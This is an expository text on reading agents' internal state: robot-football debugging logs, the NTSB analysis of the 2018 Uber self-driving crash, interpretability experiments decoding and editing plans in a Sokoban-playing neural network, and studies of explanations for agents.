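About 83 seconds into one match, two CMUnited defenders, players 2 and 5, seemed to pass the ball back and forth near their own goal, where an opponent who intercepted it would have an easy chance to score. Without the log, the developers would have looked for the fault in the code that decides when to pass.

The upper layers show that neither player had decided to pass. Both times player 2 had the ball, it recorded "need to clear", meaning it was just kicking the ball away from its own goal. This was reasonable with opponents nearby, and player 5 happened to be where the ball went. Both times player 5 had the ball, it recorded "dribbling to goal", meaning the opponents' goal. This was also reasonable, because it had checked the route and found no players in the way.

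*The CMUnited-99 Champion Simulator Team*, by Stone, Riley and Veloso, gives the rules that the finished team's players used for such choices. A player cleared the ball if it was within 25 units of its own goal or had an opponent within 10 units, unless it had a very good pass or shot. A player outside those limits could dribble if the route was free. Two defenders standing near each other could therefore have different intentions, which makes it hard to guess either player's intention from the replay.

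At time 838, however, player 5 kicked the ball backwards. It had made a sensible decision but then done something else, so the developers looked in the deeper layers for what had gone wrong in between. At layer 35, they found that the player had just rejected its estimate of the ball's velocity because the ball was too far from where that estimate predicted. It had then calculated a new velocity from the ball's last two known positions, (−33.5, −23.1) and (−32.1, −23.4). The second position is about 1.4 units further towards the opponents' goal, only one simulator tick (a tenth of a second) later.

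The developers compared this estimate with the recording of the match and found that the ball had collided with the player. A collision changes the ball's velocity, so the distance between its last two positions no longer shows how fast it is moving.

A player that is wrong about the ball's velocity can kick it backward while trying to dribble forward, because a kick adds to the ball's existing motion. Suppose the player wants the ball to move forward at 1 unit per tick and believes it is already moving forward at 1.4. The player will kick backward with a strength of 0.4 to slow the ball down. If the collision has actually stopped the ball, it will roll backward at 0.4.

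The cause was therefore an error in the player's perceived world state, and the developers became more careful about when players used this method of estimating velocity. They had found one suspicious number in the log, but the log had no entry about a collision, so they needed the synchronised recording to find out why the number was wrong.

Starting from the top layer kept the search short. The developers needed only one look at player 2's decisions to rule it out as the cause of the problem. For player 5, they could skip the choice between passing and dribbling and go straight to how it carried out the dribble.

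### Two defenders who kept changing roles

In another match sequence, players 2 and 3 were well placed to stop an attacker with the ball, but they never caught up. Someone watching the replay might reasonably have suspected a fault in the code for running or intercepting the ball.

This time the developers needed only the top layer, which records each player's "action mode", its current role. A player chooses its mode based on factors such as which team has the ball, its own position on the pitch and its place in the team's formation. The player who can reach the ball fastest should usually be in "offense active" mode and try to get it. When the other team is attacking, the second-fastest should be in "defense active" mode, which means getting in the attacker's way without trying to take the ball.

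Riley and colleagues print the modes of both defenders for 36 consecutive ticks, or 3.6 seconds. Player 2 changed mode 11 times and player 3 changed 10 times. Each mode sends a player to a different place, so the defenders wasted much of their time turning. They were also in the same mode for ten ticks, so either both went for the ball or neither did.

The same entries suggest a reason. Those made in defense active mode record which team the player believes has the ball, and in 10 of those 32 the player did not know. Riley and colleagues point out that this belief sometimes affects the choice of mode, so the developers should improve either how players determine possession or how they use the result.

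Uncertainty about possession was probably not the only cause. Only 6 of the 21 mode changes began or ended at a tick where the log records possession as unknown. The true number may be higher, because the entries for offense active mode leave out possession.

Either mode would have looked reasonable at any single moment, so the developers saw the problem only when they read the modes in sequence. This was practical because the top layer of the logs had only 72 short entries for the two players. The complete logs for the same period would have contained about 600 entries, based on the published excerpts, in which a player writes eight or nine per tick.

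### How much to record

Layered disclosure takes more work than an automatic debugging tool. Developers have to design the layers for each new kind of agent and decide what it will record, and they cannot later look up anything they left out. Riley and colleagues accept this in exchange for control over what the log contains.

They also acknowledge two weaknesses of the interface. It displays everything at a chosen layer, although only a small part may be relevant. It also shows only one player at a time, which is inconvenient when diagnosing faults in teamwork. The developers had to compare two logs to see that two defenders kept changing roles. Riley and colleagues propose an interface that can display any group of players together.

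Recording only the agent's actions would have taken the least storage, but the developers would still have been puzzled by player 5's backward kick, which looked like a pass. They could instead have stored each player's entire internal state at every tick. Riley and colleagues considered this wasteful for footballers, whose decisions depend on a large amount of information, and thought that a person would struggle to read the result, but they did not measure the difference.

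In *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs*, Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker (2017) later measured how logging affected the speed of a different kind of agent. They had four agents play a fast-moving shooting game and counted how many decision cycles the agents completed in a minute with different amounts of logging. The table gives the four agents' combined total, averaged over ten runs.

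| What the agents stored | Decision cycles | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,256 | none |
| Perceptions and messages | 3,266 | 8 MB |
| The same, plus every change in beliefs and goals | 2,974 | 16 MB |
| The same, plus the lines of code they ran | 2,937 | 21 MB |
| Their complete state each time | 316 | 1,560 MB |

Storing the complete state slowed the agents to about a tenth of their normal speed. In a real-time game, agents that slow would play differently, so the log would record behaviour that would not otherwise have occurred.

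Storing only the changes slowed the agents by about 10% and still let a developer reconstruct any earlier state. Koeman and colleagues explain that a list of actions would not be enough for this, because an agent may carry out an instruction to add a belief it already has, which changes nothing, or may automatically drop a goal it has achieved, without any instruction to do so.

They also checked whether this kind of logging changed how agents behaved, using 126 student programs that each controlled either one or three robots in a simpler simulation. The same failures occurred with logging on and off. For the teams of three, it took an average of 11 runs for every known failure to recur, and in a few cases about 300. A developer without a log of the original run could therefore need many runs to see the same failure again.

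A third option is to store only the agent's inputs and run the program on them again. FC Portugal, which won the RoboCup simulation league in 2000, used this as a backup. The team had started from CMUnited's published code and extended the layered disclosure tool so that players could draw their beliefs onto the replay, next to the true positions of the ball and players. Reis and Lau, in *FC Portugal Team Description*, write that even these logs sometimes did not explain what had happened. The developers then had a player save every message from the simulator and re-ran that player offline, where they could pause it anywhere and inspect every variable.

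Replay removes the need to guess in advance what will matter, but it works only if the program does exactly the same thing the second time. FC Portugal's players made random choices only when searching for the best way to take a powerful kick, so the developers had little extra to record. Koeman and colleagues found replay less suitable for their agents, which could make random choices in many places.

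### What the 110–0 score measures

The 1999 team won all eight of its games in a field of 37 teams, with a combined score of 110–0. The margin was larger than the previous year's 66–0, but the opponents were different and neither year's team conceded a goal.

The developers also entered their 1998 team in the 1999 tournament, almost unchanged, which allows a better comparison and shows that the new team was much stronger. The old team scored 29 goals, conceded three and lost two of its seven games. It lost 2–0 to Mainz Rolling Brains, which the new team beat 9–0.

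But layered disclosure was only one of many differences between the old and new teams. The new players had special code for breakaways, in which an attacker has at most one opponent left between the ball and the goal, and Stone and colleagues report that this code produced the vast majority of the goals. The developers had also changed how players intercept the ball and when they shoot, and had used a training program to tune skills such as dribbling and kicking by trying different settings, sometimes for days. The old team was at a further disadvantage because it did not use abilities added to the simulator since 1998, such as looking to the side. To measure what layered disclosure contributed, the developers would have had to build another team with the same effort but without it.

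Stone and colleagues do credit it with many small improvements that helped the team in midfield. The two defensive errors are more convincing evidence than the score, because in both cases the developers used the log to find a specific fault that was not visible in the replay. But the developers chose these examples, and Riley and colleagues do not report how often a search through the log failed or how much rarer such errors became after the repairs.

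The individual entries are less open to doubt. When a player's program prints its estimate of the ball's velocity, it prints the same variable that it uses to plan the kick, so the developers only have to check that they have labelled the value correctly, not whether the player used it.

### Agents that explain themselves

The same approach suits other programs that store their state under names. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes belief-desire-intention agents, whose main data structures hold what the agent believes, what it wants and what it has committed to doing. Such an agent can answer questions from a record of these.

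Dennis and Oren (2021), in *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, designed a system that traces an action to the plan that produced it, the beliefs that triggered the plan, and the perceptions behind those beliefs. In one example, a person asks why a robot stopped at a waypoint instead of driving on. They agree on the robot's location and goal, but the person assumed that the terrain was still safe. The robot replies that it had perceived at time 15 that it was not. The exchange ends there because perceptions come from outside the program, so it cannot explain them.

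*The "Why did you do that?" Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) adapted tools for debugging agents so that ordinary users could ask robots why they did something. Users may want much less detail than developers do. In an example from *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026), an agent fetches its staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation lists six goals, beliefs and preferences. If the user asks why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, two are enough: its own card was available, and it prefers to use that one.

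Winikoff tested full and shorter explanations on 104 people, using descriptions of a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. In two of the six scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the machine had done the right thing than people who received no explanation.

Very short explanations can fail as well. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked 33 people to rate the usefulness of explanations for a kitchen robot's surprising actions on a scale of 1 to 5. Explanations that gave only the robot's overall goal averaged 1.59, and those that listed its beliefs extensively averaged 3.88. Explanations that gave only the facts that had determined the action did best, averaging 4.38. CMUnited's developers could find such facts themselves by moving between layers, but a program that explains itself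 has to select them for the user.

These methods do not directly apply to an agent controlled by a learned neural network, because the network's activations are not labeled as goals or perceptions. Developers can still log what passes between the parts of a larger system, such as the objects that a self-driving car's software detects or the messages that language models in a team send each other.

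## The 2018 Tempe crash: what the car's log showed it perceived

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the car, a Volvo XC90, while an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The software recorded what its parts passed to one another: which objects it had detected, how it classified them, where it predicted they would go and what it planned to do. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents, obtained these data from Uber. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a timeline of the last ten seconds before the impact.

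### What the outside record suggested

The car approached in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph, the speed limit. The road was dry and had street lighting. Herzberg was crossing from the car's left, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Several faults could have caused this. The system may never have detected Herzberg. It may have detected her but mistaken her for something else, or failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Or it may have predicted a collision but withheld braking.

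In the last 2.7 seconds before the impact, the car slowed from 44.7 to 39 mph for a right turn at the next junction. The system had made that plan 3.6 seconds before the impact. From the speed alone, an observer could mistake the slowing for a weak response to Herzberg.

The video is also misleading, because it makes Herzberg seem to step out of the dark too late for anyone to react. She becomes visible in the forward-facing cameras only about two seconds before the impact, but the car's radar had detected her 3.6 seconds earlier. Four nights after the crash, a police officer driving the same car slowly towards a colleague, who wore similar dark clothes and held a bicycle, could see the colleague from 637 feet away.

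### From detection to predicted path

The system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labeled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the usual goal of objects with that label and from the object's tracking history, the positions where the system had already detected it. For example, the usual goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane was to continue along the lane.

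The system assigned no goal to an object it labelled "other", so it treated the object as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict from their movement that they would cross, but only if it kept detecting them and labelling them as pedestrians.

Whenever the label changed, the system stopped using the object's tracking history and predicted its path as if it had just appeared.

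In the terms used for other agents, the car's sensor data are perceptions and its tracking history is internal state. The label and predicted path it gives each object are its perceived world state, and its rules for steering and braking are part of its reasoning process. The table shows what the log recorded about Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | What the entry exposes |
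|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Perception: the radar has detected her |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Perceived world: an unknown object with no goal |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Internal state: a new label, so no history |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Perceived world: traffic moving beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | Internal state: the history is lost at each switch |
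| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Internal state: the history is lost again |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Perceived world: a cyclist riding beside the car |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Reasoning: a plan to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Reasoning: an emergency, with braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Reasoning: a warning sound and a plan to slow gradually |

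The first entry shows that the system detected Herzberg, and it reported no sensor failures during the trip. It never labelled her as a pedestrian, but the wrong labels don't fully explain the crash, because a car should also avoid hitting a vehicle or a bicycle that crosses its path. The labels contributed to the crash by leading the system to predict the wrong paths for her. Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, it always predicted that she would either stay where she was or move along the next lane with the traffic.

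Her earlier positions would have shown that she was moving across the road, but Uber's system repeatedly discarded them. The footballer that kicked the ball backwards had the opposite fault, since it relied on old positions that no longer indicated how the ball was moving.

The plan to steer round her also depended on the assumption that she was stationary. It would have taken the car past her on the right, the direction she was walking. Within 0.3 seconds the manoeuvre was no longer possible.

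These entries pointed to two design decisions. The software dropped an object's history when its label changed, and it did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for people doing that. The company's test cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times.

### Why the system held back the brakes

The system's model of the road became accurate enough to show that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Its rules for braking explain what happened next.

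Uber had limited the system's braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s², which could increase by at most 5 m/s² per second. If avoiding a collision required more than this, the system suppressed braking for one second. During that second it checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber had introduced the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The system did not warn the operator when the delay began.

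If the danger remained after one second, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed only when that would prevent the collision. If the collision could not be prevented, the system sounded a warning and began to slow the car gradually, even if braking harder would have made the impact less severe.

Removing the delay alone would probably have made only a modest difference. Starting from no braking, the limit on how quickly braking could build up allows a loss of speed in 1.2 seconds of:

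½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m/s, or about 8 mph

The car was travelling at 43 mph, so it would still have been doing about 35 mph.

The car could brake much harder than that. Volvo had given it an emergency braking system, but Uber's system switched Volvo's off whenever Uber's was driving. The two companies believed their radars would interfere with each other, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritising conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements to see what its system would have done. It would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the impact, only slightly earlier than Uber's system detected the emergency. The simulated car avoided her in 17 versions, because it slowed enough for her to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

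Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, tested the same model on a closed course with a crash dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The late recognition therefore did not make the crash inevitable, and the limits on braking also mattered.

Uber changed both parts of the system after the crash. The new software kept an object's history when its label changed and could predict a pedestrian crossing at any point on the road. It no longer suppressed emergency braking, and it could brake to reduce the severity of a collision. Uber also kept Volvo's braking system on.

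In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the time of the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and avoided the collision by braking more than four seconds before that time. Uber had changed several things at once, and the new software also labelled her correctly, so the simulation doesn't show how much each change contributed.

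### The operator and the company

The car's perception log does not show what the operator in the driver's seat was watching. To find out, investigators used footage from a camera facing the operator, records from a video-streaming service and data from a tablet on which operators noted unusual events.

The operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her streaming account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She looked down again six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before it.

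She told investigators she had been paying attention to the tablet, but its data showed she had not used it in the period before the crash. Her gaze and the streaming records are better evidence of what she was thinking about than her own account, though they are not proof.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. It concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

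The National Transportation Safety Board also found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about automation complacency. It attributed all three failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture. Automation complacency is people's tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras that could have revealed phone use, but it rarely reviewed the recordings.

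Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs also contributed to the crash, as did the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

The human and technical explanations are connected, because the braking rules were reasonable only if someone was watching the road, and the system did not warn the operator until 0.2 seconds before impact.

### Why the labels were wrong

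The log records how the system labelled Herzberg but not why it chose those labels. The NTSB says in one place that the system never labelled her as a pedestrian, or predicted her path correctly, because she was not at a crosswalk and the design did not allow for jaywalking. Elsewhere it says that the system could identify pedestrians but did not assign them jaywalking as a goal. This second explanation accounts for the wrong path prediction better than it accounts for the wrong labels.

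The bicycle at her side may have changed the outline the lidar detected, or the system may have been less likely to label an object in a traffic lane a "pedestrian". To test the first explanation, an engineer could remove the bicycle from the recorded sensor data, run the classifier again and see whether the label changed.

The log is fairly trustworthy. Uber supplied it, but the NTSB compared its record of the car's movements with data from Volvo's own recorders, and the two agreed. There was no second record of the labels, because Volvo's pedestrian detection was switched off. Still, the software used these labels and predicted paths to plan the car's movements, as the footballers' software did with its logged estimates.

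### What automated cars must record

When the NTSB published its findings in 2019, US federal guidance listed data recording among 12 safety elements for automated vehicles, but developers did not have to follow it. California required companies testing there to report crashes and, each year, how often their automated systems had disengaged. Observers can learn little about what a car perceived from a count of its switches out of automated mode.

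UN rules for ordinary event data recorders focus on the car itself. The 2021 text on EUR-Lex defines entries such as anti-lock brake activity and airbag warning lamp status.

A UN forum adopted a broader rule, the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) issued a notice on 30 July giving the countries in the underlying 1958 agreement six months to object, and the regulation will fail if more than a fifth of them do. The United States helped draft the regulation but does not belong to the agreement.

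The regulation requires cars to have a data storage system for automated driving. UN News (2026) reports that this system must record safety-relevant data and make them available for oversight. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the guidance is to store a list of time-stamped events, such as when someone switches the automated system on or off. It also recommends a more detailed record around a collision or similar event, including the car's movements and sensor data.

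The list of events can show who was in control. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* notes that in Great Britain, who was in control could determine whether the company behind the system or the person on board is legally liable. But in Tempe the operator disengaged the system when she took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before the impact, so a careless reading of the mode changes would suggest that a human had been driving.

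The more detailed record should help with such cases. A correction listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) requires camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. In Tempe, the images would have covered the whole period from the first detection to the impact, though Herzberg would have been visible in them for only the last two seconds.

CLEPA, the European association of car-parts makers, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that having to store non-essential data would needlessly raise costs.

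The new rules appear to cover some of what a car perceives, as well as its actions and mode changes. In February 2026 the group drafting the recording requirements approved definitions for "detected objects". GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of the group's work do not mention predicted paths. A record of the Tempe crash without predicted paths could show that the car detected something 5.6 seconds before the impact, but not that it repeatedly predicted Herzberg would stand still.

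## A puzzle-solving network whose plans were read from its activations

A neural network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban writes out no reasoning and, unlike the robot footballers and the Tempe car, keeps no readable log. Researchers have to examine its activations to learn why it makes a move.

In Sokoban, a player walks around a small grid of walls and open floor and has to get four boxes onto four targets. The player pushes a box by walking into it and cannot pull it back, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

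Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) report in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that the network's player sometimes walks in a loop back to where it started before it moves a box. The loop changes nothing on the board and every step lowers the score, so in a replay it looks like a fault that training should have removed. The network receives the whole board at every step, so the player isn't walking around to see more of it.

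### What the network computes between moves

The network learned by reinforcement learning. It gained 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing a level, and lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. Its developers didn't give it a planning procedure or a model of what its moves would do. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), which introduced the design, explains that they kept the network general and relied on it to learn to plan through ordinary training.

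The design is called a deep repeating ConvLSTM. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a network that carries numbers forward from one moment to the next. "Conv" is short for convolutional, which here means that the network arranges those numbers like the board. Each square has its own list of 32 numbers in each layer, and each update combines a square's numbers with those of its neighbours. The network is "deep" because it has three layers, and "repeating" because it runs through all of them three times before each move. Each run through the layers is called a tick.

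The network keeps its activations between moves, so a step that achieves nothing on the board still gives it three more ticks of computation. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the network paced to get this extra computation.

### Giving the network time for free

To test whether the network paces to gain time, the researchers added "thinking steps", in which they showed it the same board again and did not carry out its move. If it does pace for that reason, the extra time should make the pacing unnecessary.

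On medium-difficulty levels, the researchers recorded 13,702 loops, most of which began in the first five steps. Six thinking steps before the first move eliminated about 75% of these early loops.

They also replaced the loop with the same number of thinking steps when the player was about to start one. In at least 60% of levels, the player then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more. A typical training level takes 30 steps to solve, so the walking itself usually made little difference.

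Finally, they trained new networks that could stand still for a penalty of between 0.05 and 0.1 points. The smaller the penalty, the more often the networks stood still, but the total number of steps they spent standing still or walking in loops stayed about the same.

Six extra thinking steps also raised the network's success rate by 4.7%. The network solved some levels only with this extra time. Without it, the network pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early in those levels. In one of them, it blocked one box's route while pushing another to its target. After six thinking steps, it moved the boxes in an order that left room for both.

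Taufeeque and colleagues think a small fraction of the loops are accidents. When a level has become impossible, the player also walks in circles until time runs out, which is unrelated to preparing a first move. The researchers call the pacing deliberate, but this need not mean the network represents an intention to stall. A probe they trained to detect whether the player was in a loop scored only 31%, against 12.8% for always answering yes. The experiments show that training rewarded the pacing because it gave the network time.

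### Reading a plan square by square

To find out what the network does with its time, researchers had to look inside it. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own copy, which solved 97.3% of new levels of the standard difficulty. They guessed that a planning network would store two facts about each square:

- whether the player will step onto it again, and if so from which direction
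- whether the player will push a box off it again, and if so in which direction

Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. The researchers found the correct answers by letting the network finish the level. They then trained linear probes on 3,000 games to predict the answers from the 32 numbers for that square in one layer. They tested the probes on another 1,000 games.

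A probe that always predicted "never" would be right about nine times in ten for boxes, so accuracy would be misleading. The researchers instead used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most of the true cases of an answer and raises few false alarms. A perfect score is 1. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over the five answers, for probes on the network's second layer. The last column gives the scores of similar probes that received the board instead of the network's activations.

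| Prediction | Squares the probe reads | From the network | From the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's steps | 1 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Player's steps | 9 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Box pushes | 1 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Box pushes | 9 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The network's activations therefore contain information about future moves that a linear probe cannot get from the board. Probing the activations at the eight neighbouring squares as well adds little, so the network stores most of what it has computed about a square at that square's own position.

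When the researchers drew the decoded answers on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from tick to tick, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, until they met. Several routes often grew at the same time.

In one level, the first route for a box ran down a short corridor, and pushing the box that way would have cut the player off from another box and its target. Over the next few ticks, a longer route replaced it. In other levels, two boxes had routes to the same target until one switched to a different target. The network formed another route when the researchers added a wall across a planned one during a game, but it sometimes kept its old route when they removed a wall to open a shortcut.

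The researchers picked these examples, mostly from levels they had designed to make plans easy to see, and the decoded plans often contain mistakes. But over 1,000 games in which the network had five thinking steps, the decoded plans predicted its later moves better as the number of ticks increased.

Taufeeque and colleagues used a similar probe for box pushes on hard levels. When the player began pacing in a loop, the probe's F1 score was 51%, compared with 68% at the same point in games without a loop. The score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during loops and 0.60 outside them. On average, then, the player paced when its plan was poor, and the plan improved faster while it paced, although individual loops varied a lot.

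Bush and colleagues also tested levels in which the nearest target lay at the entrance to a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto the nearest target sealed the corridor. The network could solve at least half of these levels with no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed three steps when it was 14 squares long. One would expect this if the network had to build a route backward from the far end before it could avoid the mistake.

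### Writing a different plan into the network

Good probe scores alone do not show that the network uses this plan. The network could be choosing each move by rules of thumb, and a probe might still predict those moves from activations that describe the board in enough detail. In that case, changing the decoded information would not change the route.

Bush and colleagues designed 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Left alone, the network chose the short route. The researchers then edited the activations of chosen squares:

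g′ = g + wₖ

Here *g* is the square's list of 32 numbers in one layer, and wₖ is the set of weights the probe uses to score answer *k*. The researchers added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded only if the player solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of a similar size with random weights.

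| Layer edited | Player's route, probe weights | Player's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits succeeded about 30% of the time in most conditions, so disturbing the activations sometimes makes the player take the long route. The evidence is the difference in success rate between the two kinds of edit, which is smallest for boxes in the first layer. In the researchers' illustrated examples, the decoded plan also changed to the long route.

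Other edits improved the network's play. Without thinking steps, it could not solve any of 200 further corridor levels. When the researchers wrote in an arrow directing the player into the corridor, or the first box out of the way, it solved levels it would otherwise have failed. The effect depended on the layer edited. In the second layer, for example, changing only the box's arrow worked no better than a random edit.

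These experiments are stronger evidence than a deletion would be, because the researchers chose a route in advance and wrote it into the activations, and the player then took that route.

Taufeeque and colleagues made a harder test, on standard difficult levels instead of specially designed ones. They changed the activations only as much as necessary to raise the probe's score for a chosen direction to a set value, α:

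h′ = h + max(0, α − h·p) × p ÷ ‖p‖²

Here *h* is the original list of activations and *p* is the probe's weights for that direction. The researchers also set the scores for the other answers to zero. The table shows how well each fact could be decoded and how often an edit changed the player's action as intended. In the last column, a case is a success if an edit worked for any of the alternatives the researchers tried.

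| Decoded fact | F1 score | Average success of edits | Success with any alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of player's steps | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the player will move next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |

Only edits to the box directions had a large effect, although the F1 scores were consistent with all three facts being part of the plan. Even these edits often failed when the new direction would have trapped the box against a wall. When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually worked out a better plan and followed that instead. The researchers suspect that editing one square at a time leaves contradictory information in the others.

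### Finding the plan without a probe

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a simpler way to read the plan. The numbers at the same position in every square's list of 32 form a channel, which can be viewed as a map of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels in the three layers and found 59 that hold parts of a path. One of these, for example, is strongly active on squares from which the player will push a box to the right.

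Some of these channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. This lets the network plan for two boxes that will cross the same square in different directions. The network keeps the later push in a long-term channel until the earlier one is over, then moves it to a short-term channel.

The researchers also worked out from the network's weights how it builds a path. Certain weights extend a path by one square in its current direction, and weaker ones make it turn. Where a path runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few squares, so that another route can replace it. If two directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one usually remains. When the researchers made the negative values at one wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

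To check that the network needs these channels, they erased what the channels had carried over from the previous step. Erasing this from the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing it from a random 37 of the path channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%, so the difference was not just due to the number of channels.

Editing the channels directly also worked better than editing with probes, raising the success rate from 82.5% to 86.3% for box pushes and from 20.7% to 53.2% for the player's steps. Editing the channels that hold only the next move succeeded 99.7% of the time. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that a probe gives weight to any channel that helps it predict, including channels that only correlate with the plan. The earlier edits to the player's steps therefore failed partly because they were done poorly. Poor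 edits could also explain weak results elsewhere, such as those from a language model in a later case.

Reading the plan also showed why the network usually takes the shorter of two routes. It favours a path that connects early and strongly, and since paths grow a square at a time, this is usually the shorter one. An observer who saw only the network's behaviour might conclude that it compares the routes' lengths. But when the researchers gave it two partly built plans, one for a route of 13 squares and one for a route of 7, each with two squares missing, it completed both. It then chose the longer route. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter.

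In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the network does not search by comparing several plans, because they could not find where it stored a value for each one. But their later work found competing paths, and the strength of a path's activations partly serves as its value.

### Whether the method would work elsewhere

A probe can detect only what researchers train it to detect, so Bush and colleagues also tested other ways the network might store its plan. If it stored the plan as an ordered list of actions, a probe should be able to decode what the network would do two, three or ten steps later. Probes that read a whole layer did only slightly better at this than probes that read the board, so the researchers rejected the idea. They also trained probes to predict only whether the player would use a square again, ignoring direction. These scored only a little higher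 than the probes that included direction, which suggests that the network does store directions.

Inspecting the channels answers this objection better, because it revealed the same directions without training a probe. The researchers still had to interpret the channels themselves, and they could not label 21 of the 96. But an automatic method found similar channels in four more networks they trained separately.

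The network is also very small, with 1.29 million parameters. Taufeeque and colleagues consider this an advantage because the network is complex enough to plan but simple enough to analyze. Even so, they cannot explain how it determines when to switch boxes, or why slightly changing an obstacle sometimes changes its plan.

The most serious limitation is that a grid puzzle suits this method unusually well. The network's activations have the same layout as the board, so researchers knew where to look for a plan involving a particular square. Bush and colleagues acknowledge that many other agents lack such a layout. For those agents, researchers would have to probe whole layers, perhaps with nonlinear probes.

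They did find plans they could decode and edit in a Sokoban network with no memory between moves, and preliminary signs of planning in a network that plays a small version of Pac-Man. But both networks are convolutional and the games take place on a grid, so neither result shows how well the method would work on an agent whose activations are not arranged like its world.

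## What viewers of a strategy-game agent needed to be shown

Researchers who can read an agent's hidden state still have to decide how much of it to show other people. Most people watching the Sokoban network would learn nothing from its lists of 32 numbers. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) tested which information helped people without AI training understand an agent playing a simple strategy game.

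### One tank and four targets

The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants, and each turn it must attack an object in one of them. It gains points for damaging enemy objects and loses points when it or its allies take damage. After destroying something, it moves to a new map with its remaining health. A large enemy fort may be worth more points than a small one, but it also does more damage to the tank.

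The agent learned by reinforcement learning, with a separate neural network for each of six kinds of reward, such as the reward for destroying an enemy fort. Each network predicts how much reward of its kind the agent will eventually collect if it makes attack *a* in situation *s*. The agent picks the attack with the highest total:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

The researchers drew these predictions as bars, six for each of the four possible attacks. The bars show part of the agent's reasoning, since the agent chooses an attack by comparing the total for each one.

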